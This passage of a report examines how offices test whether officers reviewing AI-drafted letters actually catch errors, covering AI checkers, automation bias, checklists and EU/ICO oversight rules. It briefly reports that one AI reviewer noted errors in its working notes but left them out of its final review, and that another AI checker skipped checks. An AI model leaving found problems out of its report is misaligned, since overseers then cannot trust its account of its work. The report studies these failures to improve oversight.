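| Time | Median review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue | A reasonable median can hide many letters approved in seconds |
| Information | Decision records with missing fields | Officers may fill in the fields without using them |
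| A judgement of her own before seeing the AI's | Share of decisions with an earlier judgement on record, and how often the two differ | An officer may enter a guess to get to the draft |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted errors over time, and override rate compared with the AI's error rate | Overrides may be false alarms |

Ghanem concludes that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing. That is fair if the reviewer has seen enough items. An officer who catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms still has about a 9% chance of reviewing 100 letters without an override. Over the 2,000 letters that each officer reviews in a month, that chance is close to zero.

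**Review times.** Averages are particularly unhelpful. An officer who spends ten seconds on half of her letters and almost eight minutes on the rest averages four minutes, which is what the office planned for. The office should instead count the letters that officers approved faster than anyone could have checked them. Long times are harder to interpret, because the letter may have been open while the officer was on the phone.

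Long runs of approvals occur by chance more often than people expect. A careful officer with an override rate of 7.3% would have about three runs of 50 or more approvals every month, and a run of 100 or more about once a year. If she stopped raising false alarms and still caught 80% of errors, she would have about four runs of 100 or more every month. An alert set at 100 approvals would therefore go off most often for one of the best officers. A long run is stronger evidence of careless review when review times are also very short.

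Officers can find some errors only by comparing the letter with the case file. If they opened the file for 60% of letters, and these errors are spread evenly across the letters, they caught at most 60% of these errors. Like the override calculation, this gives an upper limit, because someone can open a file without reading it. Officers who learn that the software counts opened files may also start opening every one, which would raise the figure without improving the review.

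Even much more detailed activity records can be ambiguous. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded the keystrokes, cursor movements, gaze and heart activity of 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, but at other times its code failed visibly or contained a defect that gave no warning. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many of those who missed them had been active. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Similarly, an officer may miss a wrong amount even when the log shows that they scrolled through the whole case file and checked the claimant's name three times.

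### Using logs to choose the sample

Logs are most useful for deciding which letters to recheck. Suppose that officers dealt with 1,000 of the month's letters in under 30 seconds without opening the case file. The office makes these a separate group and has someone re-review 300 of them, along with 300 of the other 9,000. It finds 9 errors in the fast group and 3 in the rest:

- Fast group: 1,000 × 9/300 = 30 escaped errors
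- Other letters: 9,000 × 3/300 = 90 escaped errors

The fast letters went out with an error rate of 3%, the same as the AI's drafts, so the officers seem to have caught nothing in them. The other letters had an error rate of 1%, which suggests that officers caught about two thirds of the errors. Both estimates are rough because there were so few errors in each group. But the office now knows that stopping instant approvals would prevent at most about 30 of the 120 errors that officers missed. The rest, at least about 90, were in letters that officers did spend time on.

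This comparison assumes that the AI's drafts were equally reliable in both groups. Officers may approve some letters quickly because they know those letters are simple and rarely wrong. If only 1% of such drafts contain an error, an escape rate of 1% would look better than the overall 3% even though officers had caught no errors. The office therefore needs to measure the drafts' error rate separately for each group.

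## Does adding an AI checker make up for a careless person?

An office whose officers miss too many errors may add software instead of staff. An *AI checker* compares each draft letter with the case file and flags anything that looks wrong, but an officer still decides whether to release the letter.

### Errors that get past both

Suppose a careful officer misses 20% of errors and the AI checker misses 30%. If their misses are independent, she also misses 20% of the errors that the AI has missed, so 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% get past both. Of the office's 300 monthly errors, 18 would escape instead of 60. But if she misses half of what the AI misses, 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% get past both, and 45 escape. In general:

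share missed by both = share the AI misses × share of those that the person also misses

Her overall miss rate can be a poor estimate of the last number in the formula. The AI misses 90 errors a month and she misses 60. If all of her 60 are among the AI's 90, the same 60 errors escape as would without the AI.

Rushed officers miss 60% of errors. For a rushed officer with an AI checker to do as well as a careful officer alone, the AI would have to catch at least two thirds of the errors, independently of what the officer catches. The officer would also have to act on every correct flag, which people in a hurry may not do.

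Misses can overlap even when neither reviewer influences the other, because some errors are hard for both. In the earlier example, officers caught 82% of 200 wrong digits and 31% of 100 misapplied rules. Here are two AI checkers the office might add:

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits caught | 90% | 60% |
| Misapplied rules caught | 30% | 90% |
| All errors caught | 70% | 70% |
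| Errors a month that get past both officer and AI | 52 | 21 |

Multiplying the overall miss rates (35% for the officers and 30% for the AI) would predict about 32 escaped errors with either checker. More errors than that escape with Checker A because it is good at finding the ones officers already catch. An office should therefore choose a checker based on how well it finds the errors its officers miss, which the checker's overall score may not show.

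### What AI checkers catch

In tests on scientific papers, only the best AI checkers caught two thirds of the errors. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together the systems caught 93.

The AI models found nearly all of the first errors Litvak planted because they were too easy. He then made harder ones, partly by deleting important text. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all of their measures, and no system flagged that it was missing. An AI checker could likewise overlook a missing paragraph about appeal rights, unless the office gives it a list of what each letter must contain.

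The seven shared misses also show that AI checkers are far from independent. If eleven systems with these scores had missed errors independently, there would have been only about a 1.5% chance that at least one of 100 errors got past them all. Running the same model three times didn't help either, so an office gains little by having one AI recheck its own work.

Litvak did not measure false positives. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether they were right beyond matching them to the planted errors. An AI did most of the matching, with some spot checks.

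Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers and graded each one as subtle, clear or blatant. These are the average shares that the AI systems found, leaving out two that found almost nothing:

| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
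| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

Systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones, but still missed many of the blatant ones. Among the general errors, however, they found subtle ones more often than clear ones because the subtle ones were typos and repeated words, which are easy to spot.

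Citation errors were the hardest to find, probably because a reviewer often has to open the cited paper to spot them. Zubeldia and colleagues built a system, Skepthical, that always opens the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other system in the main comparison found more than 27%. The coding agent Claude Code, one of those other systems, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. An AI checker with access to the case file may not open it either, so the office should program the software to always check the work against the file rather than leave that to the AI.

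The share of errors caught also varied widely with the model and its instructions. Given the same one-sentence instruction, three leading models found 61%, 37% and 12% of the astrophysics errors. Detailed instructions raised the weakest model's share to 37%. An office therefore has to measure the catch rate of the exact model and instructions it intends to use, and measure it again after changing either.

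For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were clearly wrong. This differs from the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct items that are flagged. Flags about mathematics were wrong much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Zubeldia and colleagues also measured how much different systems' detections overlapped. With detailed instructions, Claude Code missed 39% of the astrophysics errors and Skepthical missed 29%. If these misses had been independent, both systems would have missed about 11% of the errors. The reported correlation implies that both missed about 17%.

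AI checkers do much worse on some kinds of error. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested their system on 115 papers, each with one planted error of logic. It found 27% of the errors, and the strongest comparison system found 21%. It had recorded some of the errors it missed in its working notes but left them out of its final review. If the letters office added a checker that caught only 27% of errors, about 131 errors a month would still get past both the rushed officers and the checker, even if their misses were independent.

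All of these errors were planted, so the systems may do better or worse on real ones. Litvak also points out that the models have had several upgrades since his tests.

### Whether people and AI miss the same errors

People and AI reviewers seem to notice different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares their comments on files that tell AI agents how to work. Formatting accounted for 19% of the AI's comments and 3% of the people's, while missing content accounted for 5% of the AI's and 25% of the people's. In 109 of the 139 cases where both reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. In a separate test, AI reviewers looked at changes that had drawn 1,912 concerns from people, and the best AI reviewer reproduced 3.9% of those concerns.

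*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) similarly reports that AI reviewers of scientific papers concentrated on concrete technical problems, while people concentrated on broader judgements.

These differences are a good reason to use both. But reviewers' concerns include matters of opinion, so neither comparison measures the share of real errors that a person and an AI would both miss. The human reviewers also wrote these comments independently, and people may look less carefully when they know an AI has already checked the work.

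### When one reviewer relies on the other

An officer has a sensible reason to check less once the office adds an AI checker. If the checker catches 210 of the 300 errors, about 9,790 letters remain, and only 0.9% of them are wrong. In Lijo's model of checking time, with the values used earlier, an officer who knows this spends less than half a minute on each remaining letter and finds 8% of the errors. About 83 errors escape each month, compared with 85 if she worked without the AI checker, so almost all of the benefit is the time she saves.

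She may check even less if she overestimates the AI. If she approves every letter the AI has not flagged, all 90 errors it missed will get through, which is more than the 60 she would have missed by working carefully on her own.

An AI reviewer can also check less because of its assumptions about the work, as happened in Lijo's experiment with business briefs. The AI's instructions put the time needed to look up a figure at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours. Checking all nine figures in a brief would take 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong (27 ÷ 600 minutes).

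Lijo told the AI that the error rate was 3%, but 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) contained a wrong figure. Given the false 3% rate, the AI looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed nine of the 12 errors, so its catch rate fell from 100% to 25%.

Whenever the AI looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so errors got through only when it didn't look up such a line. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews it noted that the figure was unverified and then looked nothing up, and seven errors got through.

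Lijo's study was small and tested one model on planted errors, with no people involved. The AI was also following the costs in its instructions, and skipping the checks would have been right if the true error rate had been 3%. An AI checker with different instructions might behave differently. The office can easily avoid the risk by not telling its checker how reliable the drafts are or whether an officer has approved them. Lijo cites a 2026 study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, in which AI code reviewers regained their ability to find errors when the researchers removed misleading descriptions of the code.

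### Reviewing what the AI does not flag

The office also has to decide what officers do with letters that the AI has not flagged. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this choice for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. The simulation uses official records of past payment errors, but its catch rates are assumptions:

- The AI flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the case file, such as mistyped wages. It flags none of those that leave no trace, such as pay from a job that nobody declared.
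- Reviewers correct 80% of the errors that the AI flags.
- When reviewers search part of a case without a flag to guide them, they have a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in that part.

States with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) started at or above that level. Reviewing only the AI's flags brought 19 of them below 6%, while reviewing the flags first and then searching the unflagged cases brought 26 below 6%.

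Chohlas-Wood then lowered the AI's flagging rate from 80% to 60%. Flags alone brought 17 jurisdictions below 6%, and the combined method brought 25. When Chohlas-Wood instead lowered reviewers' success with flagged errors from 80% to 60%, the numbers were 17 and 24. Ordinary review can catch errors that the AI missed, but not errors whose flags a reviewer wrongly dismissed, because flagged cases get no further search in this version of the method.

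The letters office can see both effects with invented rates. Here officers catch half of the errors in any unflagged letters they review:

| Flagging and correction | Escaped errors if officers review only flagged letters | Escaped errors if officers also review the rest |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags 70% of errors, officers correct 80% of those | 132 | 87 |
| AI flags 50%, officers correct 80% of those | 180 | 105 |
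| AI flags 70%, officers correct 60% of those | 174 | 129 |

When the AI flags fewer errors, 48 more errors go uncaught if officers review only the flagged letters, but 18 more if they also review the rest. When officers dismiss more correct flags, 42 more errors go uncaught either way.

Having a colleague recheck dismissed flags would be a quick remedy. If 80% of flags are right, as in the simulation, then in the first row of the table the AI flags 210 faulty letters and about 52 correct ones. If officers dismiss all of the false flags and 42 of the true ones, the colleague has about 94 letters to recheck, nearly half of which contain an error. That takes just over six hours a month.

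Chohlas-Wood describes AI's ability to find SNAP payment errors as largely unproven, so the simulation cannot predict how many states would succeed. Its comparison between missed flags and dismissed ones is more useful, because it follows from how the review works. But the assumed 50% for ordinary searches may be too high, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as they would be once the AI has removed most of them.

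### A test with four arms

People and AI can do well together. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in which a court can rule without hearing from the person being sued. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

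Researchers built an AI assistant that quotes the passages behind each of its recommendations, and tested it in a randomised study of 66 law students. Students who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those who did not, and 25.9% faster. The students were not doing live court work and had more time than court staff, so the study is weak evidence about how rushed people would use the same assistant.

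*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) says user studies should examine, among other questions, whether reviewers correct an AI's errors or pass them on. The letters office could test this by planting errors in letters and comparing four arms: no checker, a person only, the AI only, and both. For the no-checker arm, the office already knows how many errors it planted. For the AI-only arm, it can run the AI on all the letters and treat each flag as a rejection. Officers in the other two arms review the same letters, but nobody sees a letter twice. Someone who doesn't know which arm a letter came from then checks the final versions, including any changes officers made.

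Suppose the office gets these results:

| Arm | Errors missed | Escaped errors a month |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100% | 300 |
| Person only | 20% | 60 |
| AI only | 30% | 90 |
| Both, predicted from independent misses | 6% | 18 |
| Both, predicted from which errors each missed alone | 15% | 45 |
| Both, as tested | 24% | 72 |

To get the 15% prediction, the office lists the errors that the AI missed, which are 30% of all errors, and finds that officers working alone missed half of them. Officers working with the AI missed 80% of the errors on that list, or 24% of all errors. They therefore did worse on these errors than officers working alone, even though they acted on every correct flag.

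The difference between 6% and 15% comes from errors that are hard for both the officers and the AI, and a checker with different strengths could reduce it. The difference between 15% and 24% suggests that officers checked less because the AI was there. To counter this, the office could have officers enter the repayment figure from the case file before they see the AI's result, then run the test again.

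The office should compare false alarms too. If the person and the AI each wrongly reject 5% of correct letters, independently, and either can send a letter back, the pair will reject 9.75%. That is about 946 letters a month, compared with 485 for either one alone.

To find out whether the AI makes up for haste, the office has to test officers with and without it, both at the normal pace and in half the normal time. It can then compare rushed officers who have the AI with unhurried officers who don't. If the rushed officers with the AI miss no more than 20% of errors, the AI has made up for the haste, at least for the kinds of error in the test.

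A test like this can detect a large benefit more easily than a small one. The office needs about 90 faulty letters in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors missed from 20% to 6%. At a 3% error rate, that means 3,000 letters and 200 hours of officers' time per arm. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 900 faulty letters and 2,000 hours per arm. An office with five officers could manage the first test with help, but not the second.

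### Switching the AI checker off

An AI checker can also fail after it has passed its tests. The office should test what happens both when officers know about the failure and when they don't.

To test how officers cope when they know the checker has failed, the office switches it off during a staged test and tells them. The officers should work at the pace the office now expects. If the office cut the time for each letter from four minutes to two when it bought the checker, an outage would leave it with rushed officers and no AI. If rushed officers working alone catch 40% of errors, which is an invented figure, 180 errors a month would escape. The office needs a rule for outages, such as holding back letters that can wait.

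A silent failure is more dangerous because the screen still shows "no problems found". The drill lead tests for it by planting letters with errors the AI normally flags and hiding the flag on a random half of them. The test works like a reliance drill and uses the same blocks to stop the letters from going out. She should not hide flags on real letters, because that would remove a protection claimants rely on.

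Suppose officers catch 80% of these errors without the AI, but only 35% when the screen shows a clean result. If the checker stopped working and officers caught 35% of all errors, 195 would escape each month until somebody noticed the fault, more than three times as many as before the office bought the checker.

An individual officer would probably not notice immediately if the AI stopped flagging letters. If it normally flags about 2.6% of letters, an officer who reviews 100 a day has a 7% chance of seeing no flags in a day even when the AI is working. Two days in a row without flags would happen by chance only about once in 200 times, so she should then suspect a fault. The whole office normally gets about 13 flags a day, so an automatic alert could detect a complete failure on the first day.

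A partial failure is harder to notice, because the number of flags may hardly change if an update stops the checker from recognising one kind of misapplied rule. The office can test for this by preparing a fixed set of letters with several examples of each kind of error the checker is supposed to catch, and running the set through the checker each morning and after every update.

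## What can written procedures and training secure, and where do they fail?

The office may require someone to run test letters through the AI checker every morning, but this test will not reveal a fault on a morning when nobody runs it. The review likewise depends on officers following its written procedure and applying their training.

### What a procedure can secure

A procedure can settle who is responsible for each check. If it only requires "staff" to check letters, an officer and the finance team may each leave the amounts to the other. The procedure can prevent this by making the officer who releases the letter responsible for checking the amount. In its toolkit, the ICO also expects organisations to make reviewers independent, with enough influence to affect senior decisions, and to reflect this in job descriptions.

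Testers also need a written standard specific enough to show whether an officer followed it, such as "compare the repayment figure with the case file before releasing the letter" rather than "review the letter carefully".

A written rule can give staff grounds to slow down on a busy day. An officer with 80 letters left at half past four can tell her manager that the procedure forbids her to release a letter without opening the file, so she doesn't have to defend her own slowness.

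An office can stop using a faulty AI system more easily if it has already decided what to do instead. The ICO suggests having a fall-back for when reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the whole system, and agreeing how long it can be used while developers fix the problem. Suppose the AI starts miscalculating repayments, and staff write the repayment letters by hand for a week. At 20 minutes each, 250 letters would take about 83 hours instead of the usual 17. An office that has not arranged for extra staff will probably keep using the faulty drafts.

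### Work as written and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish work as managers imagine it from work as staff do it. Surgical checklists are an unusually well-studied example of the difference.

The World Health Organization has a 19-item checklist that prompts surgical teams to confirm points such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced the checklist, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study compared the same hospitals before and after, without a randomised comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

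The Canadian province of Ontario then made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared about 109,000 operations before the change with 106,000 afterwards, at 101 hospitals. Adjusted for differences between patients, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither fall was statistically significant.

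A modest benefit from the checklists is still quite possible, because the confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 lives in three months. But the interval excludes anything close to the halving in the 2009 study.

After June 2010, Ontario hospitals reported using the surgical safety checklist in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist covered an editorial on the findings by Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, under the heading *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Evidence from elsewhere supports that doubt. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. In Colorado, hospitals reported that checklists were standard practice. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015), Biffl,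 Gallagher and colleagues sent trained observers to ten hospitals and found that checklist use fell short and varied between surgical specialties.

A gap of this size could more than double the number of errors the letters office misses. Suppose a new checklist raises the catch rate from 40% to 80% when officers complete it properly, but has no effect when they just tick the boxes. If they complete it properly for 98% of letters, they will miss about 62 errors each month. If they complete it properly for only 39%, they will miss about 133, even though the log may show every box ticked in both cases.

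Poor compliance is only one explanation for the result in Ontario. In the 2019 debate *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Urbach, Dimick and colleagues disagreed about whether the checklist itself saves lives. Haynes and Gawande, who worked on the 2009 study, argued that it does when hospitals get proper support. They pointed to Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39% during a carefully supported national programme, with no such change among patients who did not have surgery. (A later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, gives 36.6%.) In England, by contrast, an early mandate without support led to very high rates of documentation but inconsistent meaningful use.

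Urbach and Dimick replied that the most striking results come from selected hospitals or patients. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at the hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, but there was no effect statewide. Hospitals that finish such a programme may have been improving anyway. The only published randomised study, at two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths, and its analysis left out patients whose teams had not followed the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, also found mixed results.

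The letters office could easily make the same mistake. Officers with time to spare may complete the checklist and catch 80% of errors, while rushed officers skip it and catch 40%. The checklist would look very effective even if it had made no difference. The office therefore has to measure the catch rate across all letters, including those where officers skipped the checklist.

A larger agency could copy the randomised study's *stepped wedge* design, in which groups adopt a change at different times in random order. With 12 similar offices, the agency could draw lots and have three adopt the checklist each month. In the second month, six offices would have it and six would not. If an AI update made the drafts worse that month, it would affect both groups, so the agency would not mistake it for an effect of the checklist. With ten planted errors per office per month, chance could still move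 the difference between the groups' catch rates by about 16 percentage points in either direction, so the agency would need to combine results from several months.

### Failures with AI

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers that use automated tools to score job applicants. Most employers thought the tools only supported their decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and selected candidates. But the ICO often saw evidence suggesting that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

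In one case study, the tool labels each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores but in practice concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicks the button.

The ICO does not say how many managers worked this way or how many of the rejected candidates deserved an interview. Employers could not easily tell from experience how many good candidates they had rejected, because they never see how those candidates would have performed. A manager who reviews only the candidates the tool rated as promising can remove weak ones it overrated but will miss strong ones it underrated.

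Letters officers might similarly read payment letters closely and approve refusals with little checking. Suppose 4,000 of the month's letters are refusals, with 120 serious errors among them. If officers catch 80% of the 180 errors in the other letters and none of those in the refusals, their overall catch rate is 48%. An auditor who sampled only payment letters would estimate the overall rate at 80%.

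A better-documented failure occurred at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading US law firm, which in April 2026 filed a motion in a New York bankruptcy court that contained citations invented by AI. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, apologised to the judge in a letter quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. He wrote that staff had not followed the firm's AI policies when preparing the motion. The firm's separate citation review also missed the invented citations, along with other errors that seemed to be at least partly human.

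Sullivan & Cromwell required lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and it tracked and verified that they had done so. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, the training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything" and made failure to verify AI output a breach of policy. These rules did not stop the motion from being filed, though they helped the firm establish afterwards that someone had broken them.

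The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports about 42 inaccuracies in the motion. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* describes a schedule of corrections that covers wrong page references and misquoted cases as well as inventions.

The published accounts do not establish who skipped which step, whether anyone was short of time, or how the second review failed. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm did not properly review the citations, which could mean that reviewers looked and missed the errors or that they hardly looked.

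One failure is also weak evidence of how often such a review fails. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, writes that a database of similar incidents grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Some of that growth may come from wider use of AI and more people looking for mistakes. The opposing lawyers found the errors in this case. They had the skill and a strong motive to check every citation, but a claimant who receives a wrong letter may have neither the case file nor a lawyer.

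The third case comes from an FDA warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. It had not reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and met the legal requirements, and the FDA treated this failure as a violation in itself.

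The company had also distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors pointed out that the law required validation, the company replied that its AI agent had never said so. Such an omission is serious because nobody can find it by rereading the procedure. If an office asks an AI to write its review procedure, someone has to compare the text with the law and the office's own rules before officers rely on it.

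The letter does not show how many of the AI's documents were wrong, or that AI caused the company's other problems. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and products released without tests for harmful microbes. If production resumes, the FDA requires an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear any AI output. It does not specify how the company should check whether that person catches errors.

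### What trials of training show

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested how doctors with AI training handled wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary medical sources.

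For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three of six | Difference after adjustment |
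|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% interval 10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given wrong advice on the other three got them right about 62% of the time (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), nearly 29 points below the doctors given sound advice.

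That gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the help that the comparison group got from correct advice. Suppose that doctors working alone would have diagnosed 75% of those cases correctly. Wrong advice would then have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, and correct advice would have raised it by about 15. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot separate the two effects.

The study also had no untrained group. It shows that wrong advice could still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped, because untrained doctors might have done just as well or much worse. The letters office can find out whether its own course helps by comparing trained and untrained recruits in its staged test.

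The kind of training may matter more than whether staff receive any. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals used an educational programme or another special measure to introduce their checklists, but the province did not require formal team training. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the 2009 study, the studies with large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checklists. In the phishing trials, brief training changed behaviour very little.

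A more basic weakness of general warnings is that they do not show an officer which letter is wrong or what to check first. An officer without time to verify everything might do better with training that sets priorities and includes practice on errors the AI has made.

### What the rules require

Legal rules on AI oversight mostly require an organisation to have competent reviewers. They say much less about testing whether those reviewers catch errors.

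Article 4 of the EU's AI Act concerns *AI literacy*, meaning the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way. It has applied since February 2025 to organisations that provide or use AI systems, whatever the level of risk. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this requirement. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, according to *AI literacy* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. EU lawmakers explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and added to the burden on small ones.

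*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That somewhat exaggerates the change, because the earlier wording, as quoted by the website Agent Liability EU, already required organisations to ensure literacy only "to their best extent". Under either version, a record of a well-designed course would help show compliance, even if officers caught no more errors after taking it.

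Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. An AI that helps a public authority decide who qualifies for benefits would be high-risk, while one that only drafts the wording of a decision already made might not be. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret, disregard and override the output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

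Neither article has taken effect yet. The Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act takes some account of careless use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" much as ISO does for medical devices. Under Article 14, oversight should reduce the risks that arise from such misuse. A provider that expects officers to approve whole pages of letters unread would arguably have to design against that. But the Act does not set a catch rate, and Article 26 does not explicitly require an employer to measure one.

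UK data protection law uses a different test, under which a decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The ICO asks whether a person can influence the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Employers must either ensure this for every candidate or apply the law's safeguards for automated decisions. Reviewing most cases properly therefore does not make up for rubber-stamping the others.

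The ICO's toolkit comes closest to asking for a test. These are some of its expectations, alongside the duties in the AI Act:

| Source | What an organisation should have | What it should test or record |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | No test of reviewers |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can oversee effectively | No set catch rate |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | Monitoring of the system, but no explicit test of what overseers catch |
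| ICO toolkit | Qualified, trained and independent reviewers with a manageable caseload | A test plan with a sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance, and a log of overrides with reasons |

The ICO also expects organisations to report test results to senior management, to check that outside contractors carry out reviews at the right stages, and to be able to reopen the decisions of a reviewer who has made mistakes.

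Even so, much of the toolkit's sampling checks the accuracy of the AI's output. Because 97% of the letters office's drafts are sound before anyone reviews them, the office could meet a documented accuracy target of 95% without learning whether its officers catch errors. To test the review as well, the office should set a separate target for the catch rate and sample letters after officers have approved them.

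### Testing the procedure itself

An office can find many faults in a procedure before it plants errors or samples letters. It can start by calculating how long the procedure takes. If the written steps take seven minutes per letter and each officer has 2,000 letters a month, following them would take her 233 hours, but she has about 133. The office then knows that officers break the procedure every day and that retraining will not change this.

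In what auditors call a *walkthrough*, the tester picks a letter with a known error and follows it from the case file to the AI's draft, the officer's screen and the post room, without letting it be sent. At each stage, she asks what the person can see, what they can do about a mistake, and what record they leave. She might find that the officer's screen shows the case file as it was the night before, so a payment made that morning is missing.

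She should also follow a letter the officer rejects, to check that the corrected version is the one that goes out. It is worth repeating the exercise with each main type of letter, and with one that passes between shifts.

People may work better when they know someone is watching, and Urbach and colleagues suggest this could explain part of the early success of surgical checklists. The office should tell staff that observers will visit but not when. Officers will still notice the observer, but they won't have had a chance to clear the queue or reread the procedure first.

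Suppose an observer watches 60 reviews. Officers tick "compared with case file" every time but open the file in only 33, or 55%. Across all reviews, the share in which officers open the file is probably between about 42% and 67%, and the range is wider if a few officers account for most of the skipped files. The observer should ask officers why they skipped the file. If it takes a minute to load, a faster system may help more than a reminder.

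Experienced officers fill the gaps in a procedure from memory, often without noticing. To find these gaps, the office can give a new employee the written text and ten practice letters, with nobody to ask, and have her write down every point where she does not know what to do. Next to "Check that the amount is correct", she might note that she cannot tell which of three amounts in the file is the right one.

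This tests the text rather than the newcomer, so about five people are usually enough to find the common problems. But a newcomer can be confident but wrong, so someone should also check her ten decisions.

**Turn each "must check" into an act that someone can see.** Nobody can observe whether an officer has considered an amount, but the software can record whether she typed it in. The office can go through its procedure line by line and rewrite each check in this way:

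| Written instruction | Act that someone can observe | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check the amount | Type the figure from the case file before the draft appears | She takes it from the wrong part of the file |
| Check that the right rule applies | Select the rule and mark the fact in the file that triggers it | She selects the rule that usually applies |
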